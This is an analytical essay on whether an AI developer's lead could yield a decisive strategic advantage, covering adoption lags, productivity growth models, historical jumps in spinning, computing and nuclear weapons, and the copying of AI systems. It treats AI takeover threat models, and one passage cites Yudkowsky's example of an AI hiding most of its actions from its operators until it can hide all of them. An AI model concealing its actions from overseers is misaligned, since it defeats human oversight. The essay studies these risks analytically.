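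But an adoption lag is different. It is how much later a technology arrives in one country than in another, and researchers estimate it from how use of the technology grows in each country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* uses the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy as its main example. The curves for different countries have nearly the same shape, but some lie further to the right and some lie lower. The distance to the right indicates how much later the telephone arrived. A lower curve means that the country used telephones less once it had them.

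Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day, 14 February 1876. Countries that got their first telephones decades later had generally not been trying to invent them. They may have lacked the money to buy them or the people trained to install them. The average of 45 years also includes the countries that were furthest behind, whereas the length of a lead depends only on the closest rival.

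Firms adopt new techniques slowly even within a rich country. Mansfield reports that after the first commercial use of an important new technique, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in its industry (coal, steel, railways or brewing) to start using it. Many of these techniques were machines, such as the continuous mining machine, so slow firms did not have to reinvent them. They may have waited because their old equipment still worked or because the new machines were expensive.

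Like lead times, adoption lags have shortened. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrinks by about 4% a year, which would halve it in about 17 years. The gap shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

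However, a technology can arrive in a country without being used much there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that over the last two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries in how soon they adopted new technologies had narrowed, but the gap in how much they used them after adoption had widened.

Bostrom's table of races has the same limitation, since it records when a country first had a technology and not how much of it the country had. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, but in 1950 it had about five and the United States had about 300. Similarly, a project could match the leader's best AI model and still lack the chips to run nearly as many copies. A lead in quantity can therefore last much longer than the lead time in the table.

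### AI developers

Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer analogy to AI than bombs or rockets. But he found it hard to give typical lags for them, because developers release software in instalments and competing programs often do different things. Grace suggested further research on the size of these lags. Language models are somewhat easier to compare, since their developers publish release dates and usually report results on many of the same tests.

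OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus the next month, and both companies reported better scores than GPT-4's on most standard tests. By this measure, OpenAI's lead lasted 11 or 12 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took 16 months to catch up. The first to be widely recognised as a rival to GPT-4 was the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024.

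The next major step spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results, in January 2025, four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1 came out in December. A Chinese developer and an open-weight model thus caught up at the same time, and sooner than any American company had caught up with GPT-4.

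These two cases show that a lead in AI can be as short as the shortest ones in Bostrom's table, even when the leader keeps its methods secret, as OpenAI did with how it trained o1. But two cases are not enough to establish a trend, and both are too old to show how far ahead the leading developers are at the end of 2026.

Test scores can also make a rival look closer than it is. A developer can train its model for particular tests, and the model may still do worse than the leader's on other work. The gap can also vary by field: a developer three months behind in mathematics might be a year behind in finding security flaws, which could matter more for a decisive strategic advantage.

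Several methods can estimate the length of a lead from test scores, and their answers can differ a lot. One is to count how long a model stays at the top of a ranking. This understates the developer's lead if the same developer made the model that replaces it.

Another way to measure a lead is to take the rival's present score and look up when the leader first reached it. This shows how much later the rival reached that score, but not how long it will need to reach the leader's present one. Suppose the leader scores 110 in July and 130 the following January, while the rival scores 100 in July and 110 in January. By this method, the rival is six months behind. But it gained only 10 points in those six months and has 20 more to go, so at the same pace it will need a year to reach 130. When the leader is speeding up, this method underestimates how long the rival will need to reach the leader's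 present score.

All of these comparisons use released models. A developer may have a much better model that it hasn't released, so the lead inside the laboratories can be longer or shorter than the public one:

internal lead = public lead + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. If Anthropic took two months to release Claude 3 after training it, OpenAI's internal lead was 17 months, compared with a public lead of 12. The two months are only an assumption, and OpenAI spent part of its seven months improving GPT-4, so the model it had in August was not yet the one it released in March. If both developers wait equally long to release their models, the public lead equals the internal lead.

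To keep a longer lead hidden, a developer would have to hold its models back for much longer than its rivals do. It might do this because it gained more from using a model in its own research than from selling it, or because it thought the model too dangerous to release. If information leaks from AI developers as quickly as it did from the firms in Mansfield's survey, rivals would probably hear of the work within a year or so, but they would still have to reproduce it.

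GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, once held a lead in cryptography that outsiders couldn't see. By 1974 its mathematicians had found two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without having agreed on a key beforehand. Academic researchers published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1978, but GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997. The agency had been two to four years ahead, yet anyone who compared the published work in 1980 would have concluded that the academics were first. GCHQ does not seem to have made much use of its head start. Bostrom considers mathematical inventions like these perhaps closer to AI than bombs are, because they need no new physical infrastructure.

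## What productivity gap a lead of a given length produces

We can convert a lead in months into a productivity multiplier if we know how fast productivity is growing. In the simplest case, the rival follows the same path as the leader, but later. A rival that is four months behind is as productive today as the leader was four months ago, so the gap equals the leader's growth over those four months. A project with a four-month lead is 10,000 times as productive as its rival only if it has become 10,000 times as productive in the last four months. A short lead can therefore replace the jump that Christiano thought unlikely only if growth is already almost as abrupt.

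### Steady growth

Suppose that productivity doubles in a constant time d, and that the leader is ahead by a time L. The leader has then had L/d more doublings than its rival, so

gap = 2^(L/d)

The lead needed for a multiplier M is

L = d × log₂ M

For M = 10,000, the base-2 logarithm is about 13.3, so the leader has to be about 13.3 doublings ahead. The table shows the lead in time for this multiplier and some of the smaller ones calculated earlier, at four growth rates.

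| Required multiplier | 3% growth a year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 (Christiano's small team) | 310 years | 27 years | 4.4 years | 13 months |
| 3,800 (Anthropic against world output) | 280 years | 24 years | 4 years | 12 months |
| 75 (Anthropic against all R&D) | 146 years | 12 years | 2.1 years | 6 months |
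| 9 (a tenth of AI R&D against the rest) | 74 years | 6 years | 13 months | 3 months |
| 2.9 (the United States against the rest of the world) | 36 years | 3 years | 6 months | 7 weeks |

If productivity grew at 3% a year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy, a small team could outcompete the rest of the world only with a lead longer than the time since the Industrial Revolution began. A four-month lead would be enough only if productivity doubled about every nine days, and a 20-month lead, the median in Bostrom's table of races, only if it doubled about every six and a half weeks.

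The length of the lead a team needs depends much less on the exact multiplier than on the doubling time. A billion-dollar team now needs a 128,000-fold gain to match the rest of the world. That is nearly 13 times Christiano's figure, but it adds only 3.7 doublings to the lead. If the doubling time is twice as long as estimated, the lead has to be twice as long too.

A chart of AI progress is a poor source for d. Some measures of AI capability double every few months, but a model that can complete two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks doesn't make its owner twice as productive. The longer tasks may cost more to run, and the owner still has to pay for all the work the model can't do.

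That remaining work can hold back productivity a great deal. If AI makes a share f of a project's work k times cheaper and leaves the rest unchanged, productivity rises by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

If AI makes 90% of the work 10,000 times cheaper, the project becomes only ten times as productive. For a 10,000-fold gain, the work that AI can't improve must make up less than 0.01% of the original costs. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because a project would change its methods to use less of whatever remained expensive.

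Doubling times measured in dollars can also mislead. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing doubled about every six months between early 2025 and mid-2026. But that ratio also rises when a company moves computers from research to serving customers, even if its technology hasn't improved.

### Accelerating growth

Grace asked her reading group why anyone would expect intelligence to explode when invested money grows at a steady exponential rate. The commenter SilentCal answered that using intelligence to improve one's own mind would be an entirely new field of investment. He added that modern economic growth looks steady to people living through it but would look explosive to a premodern society.

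If better AI speeds up the work of improving AI, the doubling time itself shrinks. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff in which capabilities double every month instead of every year, then every week and then every day. The simplest curve of this general kind is

y = 1 / (T − t)

Here y is productivity, t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula diverges, meaning that y becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The rival is at the point the leader reached L earlier, so

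gap = 1 + L / (T − t)

With a lead of four months, the gap grows as follows:

| Time left before T | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 5 |
| 1 week | 18 |
| 1 day | 120 |
| 1 hour | 2,900 |
| 18 minutes | 10,000 |

The lead produces only a small productivity gap until near the end. When the gap reaches 10,000-fold, the rival still has four months to go and is only three times as productive as the leader was when it had a year to go.

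The 18-minute figure depends on the exact curve. If productivity follows 1/(T − t)² instead, the gap is the square of the one in the table and reaches 10,000 about 30 hours before T.

Actual growth would have to slow down before then. With 18 minutes left on the first curve, productivity would have to double in the next nine minutes, faster than the bacterium *E. coli*, which takes about 20 minutes to double in good conditions. Chip factories take years to build, and AI researchers have to wait for the results of their experiments. *Limiting factors to predict AI take-off speed* proposes using such limits to forecast a takeoff, as an alternative to averaging expert opinions.

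Suppose productivity can never double in less than a month. Then the leader can grow at most 16-fold in four months, so a four-month lead can't produce a gap of more than 16-fold. A 10,000-fold gap is possible only if productivity can double in about nine days or less. If nine days is the minimum, the leader must keep up that pace for the full four months, as with steady growth. If the minimum is shorter, the leader can grow more slowly for some of that time.

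Physical limits matter much less for small multipliers. On the curve 1/(T − t), a four-month lead produces a ninefold gap 15 days before T, when productivity is doubling in about a week. The same lead produces a gap of 2.9, the figure for the United States, two months before T, when productivity is doubling in about a month. Doubling in a month is still very fast for a whole economy, but thousands of times slower than the growth a small team would need.

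### Overlapping takeoffs and gradual progress

Bostrom thinks the leader may be far ahead even if two takeoffs overlap, so in *Superintelligence* he allows for a decisive strategic advantage without a fast takeoff.

Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and raises productivity 10,000-fold, and the second project starts six months after the first. If productivity grows at a constant percentage rate, the leader finishes with a hundredfold advantage. If productivity follows 1/(T − t), most of the growth comes at the end. When the leader finishes, its rival is six months in and has only doubled its productivity, so the gap is 5,000-fold.

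However, if progress then stops at a ceiling, the rival reaches the same level six months later. The leader would have to use its advantage within those six months, and that advantage would have been small for most of its takeoff.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expects productivity gaps to stay small because slightly weaker AI will come first. Those earlier systems might raise world growth to 50% a year, and he thinks it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to get from there to 100%. A four-month lead produces a gap of about 14% at 50% growth and 26% at 100% growth.

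Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees despite having similar brains, which looks like a counterexample to smooth progress. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He expects the usefulness of AI systems to improve much more smoothly because developers will be trying to improve it.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system could have 95% of the technology without having even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little new compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go performance. He also pointed to thresholds, such as an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators and has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. If he is right, two projects could be close on every measure of technology and still differ enormously in what they can do.

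Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe. If he is right, people watching economic growth would get no warning that a short lead was about to become decisive.

A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can also produce a large gap. The definition requires a complete four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling. The curve 1/(T − t) can meet this condition, with output doubling in four years, then in two, then in one, but it still produces a 10,000-fold gap in its last 18 minutes. Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which world output sped up too abruptly to pass a test of this kind. He did not count one borderline case, the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, because output had also doubled at some point in the 1,200 years before 1200.

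*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that gradual progress can still be fast. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. If that share rose steadily, a rival one year behind would have AI that could do about 73% of jobs when the leader's could do all of them.

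If AI does 73% of the rival's work for nothing but the other 27% still costs as much as before, the formula for partial automation limits the rival to less than a fourfold gain. The leader doesn't face this limit, though it still has to pay for computers, energy and materials. So even if AI capabilities improve smoothly, there can still be a large productivity gap towards the end. Christiano's conclusion is more likely to hold if weaker AI has already made the rest of the world much more productive by then.

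### Whether faster progress makes a lead more valuable

Kokotajlo argued from history that a decisive advantage is possible in a soft takeoff. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier, as Germany in 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should have the same effect as a 30-year lead had then.

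The arithmetic is right, since the productivity ratio 2^(L/d) does not change if the lead L and the doubling time d shrink in the same proportion. But a 30-year lead at 3% growth makes productivity only 2.4 times higher. Kokotajlo was comparing military strength, which may depend more on having tanks at all than on average output. One critic replied that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel, because the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied its army.

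Another problem is that his examples were already large countries. A project with a billion-dollar budget is 17 doublings away from matching the world's output, while the United States is less than two away. A lead long enough for a large country can therefore be far too short for a small team.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that his own argument was flawed because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows while the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows equally on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks.

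If productivity doubles every two years, a team with a three-year lead is 2.8 times as productive as its rivals. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the gap depends on how much of that progress the leader keeps to itself. The gap grows to about 33,000-fold if the lead remains three years. If discoveries available to everyone cause the acceleration, the lead shrinks to 0.3 years and the gap stays at 2.8-fold.

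In a comment that the *Review* quotes, Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress sped up.

The largest estimates assume a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. Kokotajlo discussed such a case in 2025, in online comments about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, meaning produce more than all other countries combined without conquest. The other participant took the speed of progress from AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, and estimated that a six-month lead would be worth about a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He thought this might be equivalent to having 1,000 times more researchers, who also thought four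 times faster and were much smarter.

If effective computing power grows a millionfold in six months, it doubles every nine days. At that pace, a four-month lead is worth a 10,000-fold gain. The equivalent gain in researchers is much smaller. Ignoring how smart they are, 1,000 times as many researchers working four times as fast do 4,000 times as much work, and they may duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

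Kokotajlo roughly estimated that in the scenario, AI would speed up research about 100 times more for the leader than for a project six months behind. Both numbers come from one imagined future, so they show only what a very fast takeoff would imply. The other participant also expected laggards to get AI about as good as the leader's once the software explosion had ended, though Kokotajlo thought the leader might have taken over much of the physical economy by then.

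### The nearest rival and everyone else

Lead times usually describe the nearest rival, but Christiano's argument is about the whole world. If everyone else is L behind the leader, the leader out-produces them all together only when

2^(L/d) > W/B

With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, a company is twice as productive as its nearest rival. For a company the size of Anthropic, W/B (the output of the rest of the world divided by the leader's budget) is 3,800, so a twofold gap is too small by a factor of 1,900.

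In practice, most of the world would be further behind than the nearest rival, because most firms adopt new technology slowly. We can give each competitor its own budget B₁, B₂ and so on, and its own lag L₁, L₂ and so on. The leader then out-produces all of them together if

B > B₁/2^(L₁/d) + B₂/2^(L₂/d) + …

Suppose that the leader spends $34 billion a year, productivity doubles every four months, and the general economy of $128 trillion is five years behind. Five years is 15 doublings, so the general economy counts for only about $4 billion at the leader's level of productivity. A rival that has the same budget but is four months behind counts for $17 billion. Together they come to $21 billion, which is less than the leader's $34 billion, so the leader out-produces everyone else.

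If there are two such rivals, the total is $38 billion and the leader falls short. Even a single rival produces half as much as the leader and will reach the leader's present level in four months. A project could therefore pass Christiano's test against the world economy and still be far from a decisive strategic advantage.

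## How large productivity gaps and jumps have been in the past

A 10,000-fold gain is far larger than the productivity gaps economists have measured between factories and between countries, which are typically less than tenfold. Some individual tasks have become at least 10,000 times cheaper, but this took decades.

### Factories and countries

Economists usually compare factories by total factor productivity (TFP), the output a producer gets from a given combination of inputs (Syverson 2012, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*). They add up labour, machinery and materials, usually weighting each by its share of costs, and divide output by the total. Of the standard measures, TFP is the closest to the productivity multiplier, because it counts everything the producer pays for.

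Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, defined as narrowly as saw blades, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. The gaps in output per worker are larger, at more than 4 to 1 between the same two percentiles and more than 7 to 1 between the 95th and the 5th (Syverson 2004). Much of the extra gap arises because some plants have more machinery per worker.

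Plants in poorer countries differ more in how much they would gain from a little more labour and capital. According to *Sources of Productivity Growth* (Hsieh 2014), the plant at the 90th percentile would gain 1.97 times as much as the one at the 10th in the United States, 6.49 times as much in China and 8.17 times as much in India. Moving labour and capital to the plants that would gain most from them would shrink these gaps and raise total output. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow 2009) calculates that allocating them as well as the United States did would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

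That would not have been enough to catch up with the United States, where manufacturing was 2.3 times as productive as China's in 1998 and 2.6 times as productive as India's in 1994, according to Klenow (2022). Even these modest gaps may contain errors. *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2020) points out that a plant can look unusually productive because its revenue or inputs were recorded wrongly.

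The largest gaps are between whole countries. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones compared countries' output per worker in 1988, valued at common international prices. It was about 32 times as high in the top five countries as in the bottom five. Hall and Jones attributed a factor of 1.8 to machines and buildings, a factor of 2.2 to education and skills, and the remaining factor of 8.3 to productivity. Four factors of 8.3 multiplied together come to about 4,700, which is still less than 10,000.

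### Cotton spinning

Machines that do a single task have produced much larger gains. Cotton spinning in the Industrial Revolution is the classic example. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, estimated how many 840-yard hanks of yarn a British worker could spin in a day. They counted both the spinners and the children who helped at the machines as workers.

| Period | Machine | Hanks per worker per day | Gain over hand spinning |
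| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760s | Hand wheel | 8 | 1 |
| 1770s | Spinning jenny | 26 | 3 |
| 1770s | Water-frame | 51 | 6 |
| 1790s | Hand-powered mule | 141 | 18 |
| Early 1830s | Power-assisted mule | 828 | 104 |

A hundredfold gain thus took about 65 years, with output per worker doubling roughly every ten years. At first, the famous inventions raised it only three- to sixfold. The early jenny had 16 spindles, but each spindle produced only a fifth as much as a hand wheel, partly because the yarn kept breaking. Most of the gain came later, as manufacturers built larger and faster machines that needed fewer people to run them.

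Other ways of measuring the same change give very different results. Harold Catling, a historian of the mule, estimated that a hand spinner needed 500 hours to make a pound of very fine yarn, and that by 1825 a mule needed little more than one, a 300- to 400-fold gain. However, British spinners didn't make such fine yarn before the mule, so Catling had to compare the mule with Indian hand spinners.

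The gain is much smaller if we include the workers who prepared the cotton for spinning. Maw and colleagues estimate that output rose from about 94 pounds of yarn per worker per year with hand wheels to 2,919 pounds in 1850, a 31-fold gain. This somewhat understates the improvement, because the later yarn was finer. All of these figures measure output per worker, so they leave out the cost of the machines, the mills and the power to run them.

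The inventors kept little of the gain. Samuel Crompton, who invented the mule, counted more than four million mule spindles in Britain in 1811 to support his claim for compensation, and Parliament gave him £5,000. Richard Arkwright made a fortune from the water-frame, but after a court cancelled his patent in 1785, anyone could build one. Competition forced mills to charge far less for turning raw cotton into yarn, so much of the benefit went to people who bought cloth.

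British output per person grew far less than output per spinner. Estimates by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley imply that it rose by only about a quarter from all causes between 1760 and 1831. Spinning was a small part of the economy to begin with. If it took up 3% of the country's labour, even a spinning machine that needed no labour would save only that 3%.

Cheap yarn did more for the economy than that, because people bought much more of it. In 1850 about 185,000 British workers made roughly 540 million pounds of cotton yarn. Making it by hand would have taken 5.7 million workers, over half the workforce of Great Britain. That figure overstates what the machines were worth to the country, since customers would have bought only a fraction of that yarn at hand-spun prices.

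### The cost of computing

Computing has improved more than any other task for which economists have good long-run figures. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices with a person doing sums on paper. By 2006, performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure. The inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation had fallen about seven-trillion-fold.

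In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk with its adding machine could work six times as fast as one without. But before the Second World War, the productivity of computing grew by only about 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. Growth sped up abruptly around 1944, when electronic computers arrived. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of a computation halved about every 22 months, and after 1980 it halved about every 13 months. At those rates, a 10,000-fold fall took 25 years in the earlier period and 14 years in the later one.

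The index covers a huge change and joins together many different tests, so it could contain errors. Nordhaus checked it by having an ordinary personal computer add and multiply small numbers billions of times, and the result was within about 15% of the index. The figures leave out software and other things that a computer needs to be useful.

No company came to dominate the world economy through this gain. IBM, then the largest computer maker, had revenue of about $50 billion in 1985, roughly 0.4% of world output. Its competitors used the same improvements in components, and prices fell as costs did. In a separate study, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

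Cheaper computing also didn't make the economy as a whole grow much faster. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s, though more slowly from the mid-2010s, while productivity growth slowed in many countries. As with yarn, computation became so cheap that most of the remaining costs were for other things.

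### Sudden jumps

Christiano's argument is about a jump, but neither spinning nor computing improved 10,000-fold all at once. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looked for sudden gains in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs.

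The researchers defined a discontinuity as progress far above what the earlier trend predicted, and measured its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the trend.

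Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and ten events produced all of these discontinuities. On average, each trend had one about every thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers mostly chose trends they expected to contain jumps.

A discontinuity equal to many years of earlier progress can still be a small multiple of the previous level if that progress was slow. The table compares the size in years with the multiple for seven of the ten events. The multiples are based largely on *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

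| Event | What improved | Years of past progress | Multiple of previous record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 | over 2,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 | about 40 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 | about 35 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | 5 |
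| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | 5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 | 4 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | 3 |

The other three events were a second transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War. Only nuclear weapons improved anything by a factor of more than 1,000 in a single jump, and that factor was less than 10,000.

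Most of the jumps were in one feature of a product and added little to its overall value. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and eventually sold it to lay telegraph cable. The first telegraph was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Grace found that trends tracking a product feature, such as size, had an average of 4.6 jumps equal to ten years or more of progress, while other trends had an average of 0.7.

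Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that had not yet counted towards the record. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic. Once they could, all the earlier gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano relied partly on thresholds of this kind.

The jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Growth changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For a project that needs a 10,000-fold improvement, the faster growth afterwards may matter more than the initial jump, if its rivals can't copy it soon.

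### Nuclear explosives

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, and by 1960 the best were five million times as powerful, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). Atomic nuclei store far more energy than chemical bonds do, and engineers had no intermediate energy source to use first.

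Explosive power per dollar did not improve in the same way. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800, in 2014 dollars, per ton of TNT equivalent. A ton of TNT itself cost about $10,500 in 1920, and the same explosive power from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough, and it favours the older explosives because it leaves out the cost of the bomb around them. But it shows no sign of a large gain per dollar, which is what a productivity multiplier measures.

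One large explosion also does less damage than many small ones with the same total energy, because it wastes much of its force on the area nearest the blast. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons. The gain per aircraft was therefore about 220-fold, far less than the gain in energy per kilogram. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace 2015) notes that aircraft and crews seem to have been much more expensive than the bombs they carried, so the saving on them was valuable.

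In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimated that the atomic bombs of the Second World War, even including development, cost about as much per death as firebombing. He thought nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950. A tenfold gain in five years is remarkable, but it is far below the figure of 4,500.

The jump also added little at first to the total explosive power of the United States. By mid-1946 the country had built nine bombs, equivalent to about 180,000 tons of TNT. The Allies had dropped 2.7 million tons of ordinary bombs on Europe during the war. If half of that weight was explosive, the nine nuclear bombs had about 13% as much energy. The Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, had cost the equivalent of about 1% of American output in 1943, spread over a few years. Few organisations other than large states could have paid for it.

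Nuclear weapons let the United States destroy a city with one aircraft, and perhaps force an enemy to surrender without out-producing it. Christiano thought that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage, but that a two-year lead probably would not. Several commenters disagreed, because the United States had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948, and Soviet fighters could have shot down many of the slow bombers that carried them. This dispute is about military power, and output per dollar is a poor measure of that.

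Grace considered why costs might improve more smoothly than other things. One explanation is that people start a project as soon as it is slightly worthwhile, so no project becomes very worthwhile before anyone has started it. She noted that the atomic bomb doesn't fit this well, since few physicists thought it possible until shortly before governments began to build it. Another explanation is that people work hardest on the measures they care about most, and so find many small improvements. Christiano expects smooth progress in AI for much the same reason.

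### The productivity of a whole organisation

No organisation in the research described here raised its overall productivity 10,000-fold at once, or came close. The 10,000-fold gains were in single measures, such as the cost of a computation, and they took years or decades. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose fivefold in little more than a year, which is very fast by factory standards, but computing is only one of its inputs.

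This is some evidence for Christiano's view that such a jump is unlikely, but the studies were not designed to find one. AI Impacts was interested in whether a single party might suddenly own a much larger share of the world's wealth, but none of its 38 trends measures that or an organisation's productivity. The factory studies compare each plant with others in its industry, and the percentiles they report leave out the most extreme cases. A firm that created a new industry could be missing from both the trends and the factory studies.

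It is also unclear how well these cases apply to AI. Spinning machines only made yarn, so their effect on total output was limited. AI that could do most kinds of work would not have that limit. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the United States needed years to produce nuclear bombs in quantity after inventing them, whereas a developer with enough computers can copy software almost immediately.

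The survey included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs up to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition in the early 2010s, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. These trends are too few and too old to settle the question. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the chance of a large jump in any given technology quite low. It judges the arguments that AI would be different unconvincing, but not weak enough to dismiss.

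## Whether AI could give one project a jump of this size

The large gains in spinning and computing took decades, because people had to invent each improvement. AI may be different, since a capable enough system could do the inventing. Unlike a company's best scientist, such a system could be copied, and the company could set the copies to writing a better one.

### Copying

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained one owns enough computers to run a great many copies. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes that the first system able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used to train it would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

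How many copies can run at once depends on how long the training took:

copies at once = training operations / (operations per second per copy × training time in seconds)

If the training took a year, the same computers can run about 300 million copies. Training in three months requires four times as many computers, which can run about 1.3 billion copies. Karnofsky points out that 300 million is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies in his example are only about as capable as people.

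His figures were for a system built around 2036. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar estimate for the computers of 2026. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that gave them up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output is enough for the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

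A company with 5,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 50 million for a 10,000-fold increase, which is well within that range. It would have that many if a day's research took 200,000 tokens instead of 500,000. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the computers that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million copies at ten times human speed would also do the work of 50 million people. Multiplying the 20 million by a further factor for speed would be double-counting, though, because a count of tokens already includes speed.

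The estimate assumes an AI that matches a top human expert at research and costs no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that the AI runs on all the computers OpenAI uses to serve its customers, so the company would have to give up its revenue to get the full workforce.

The small team in Christiano's argument gains less from copying. With a thirtieth of OpenAI's computers, it could run about 670,000 copies. If it started with 2,000 members, its research workforce would grow about 330-fold.

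Copies also get cheaper. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy 10,000 times as many copies after 16 months to a little over four years. Some of the fall comes from better hardware, which every buyer can get, so not all of it would widen the gap between one project and the rest.

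### Research that speeds itself up

The copies could also start a software intelligence explosion by improving the software they run on. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this possibility in a 2025 report. Both also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Whether the process speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, defines r so that doubling the number of researchers multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Software therefore becomes twice as efficient if r is 1, and four times as efficient if r is 2.

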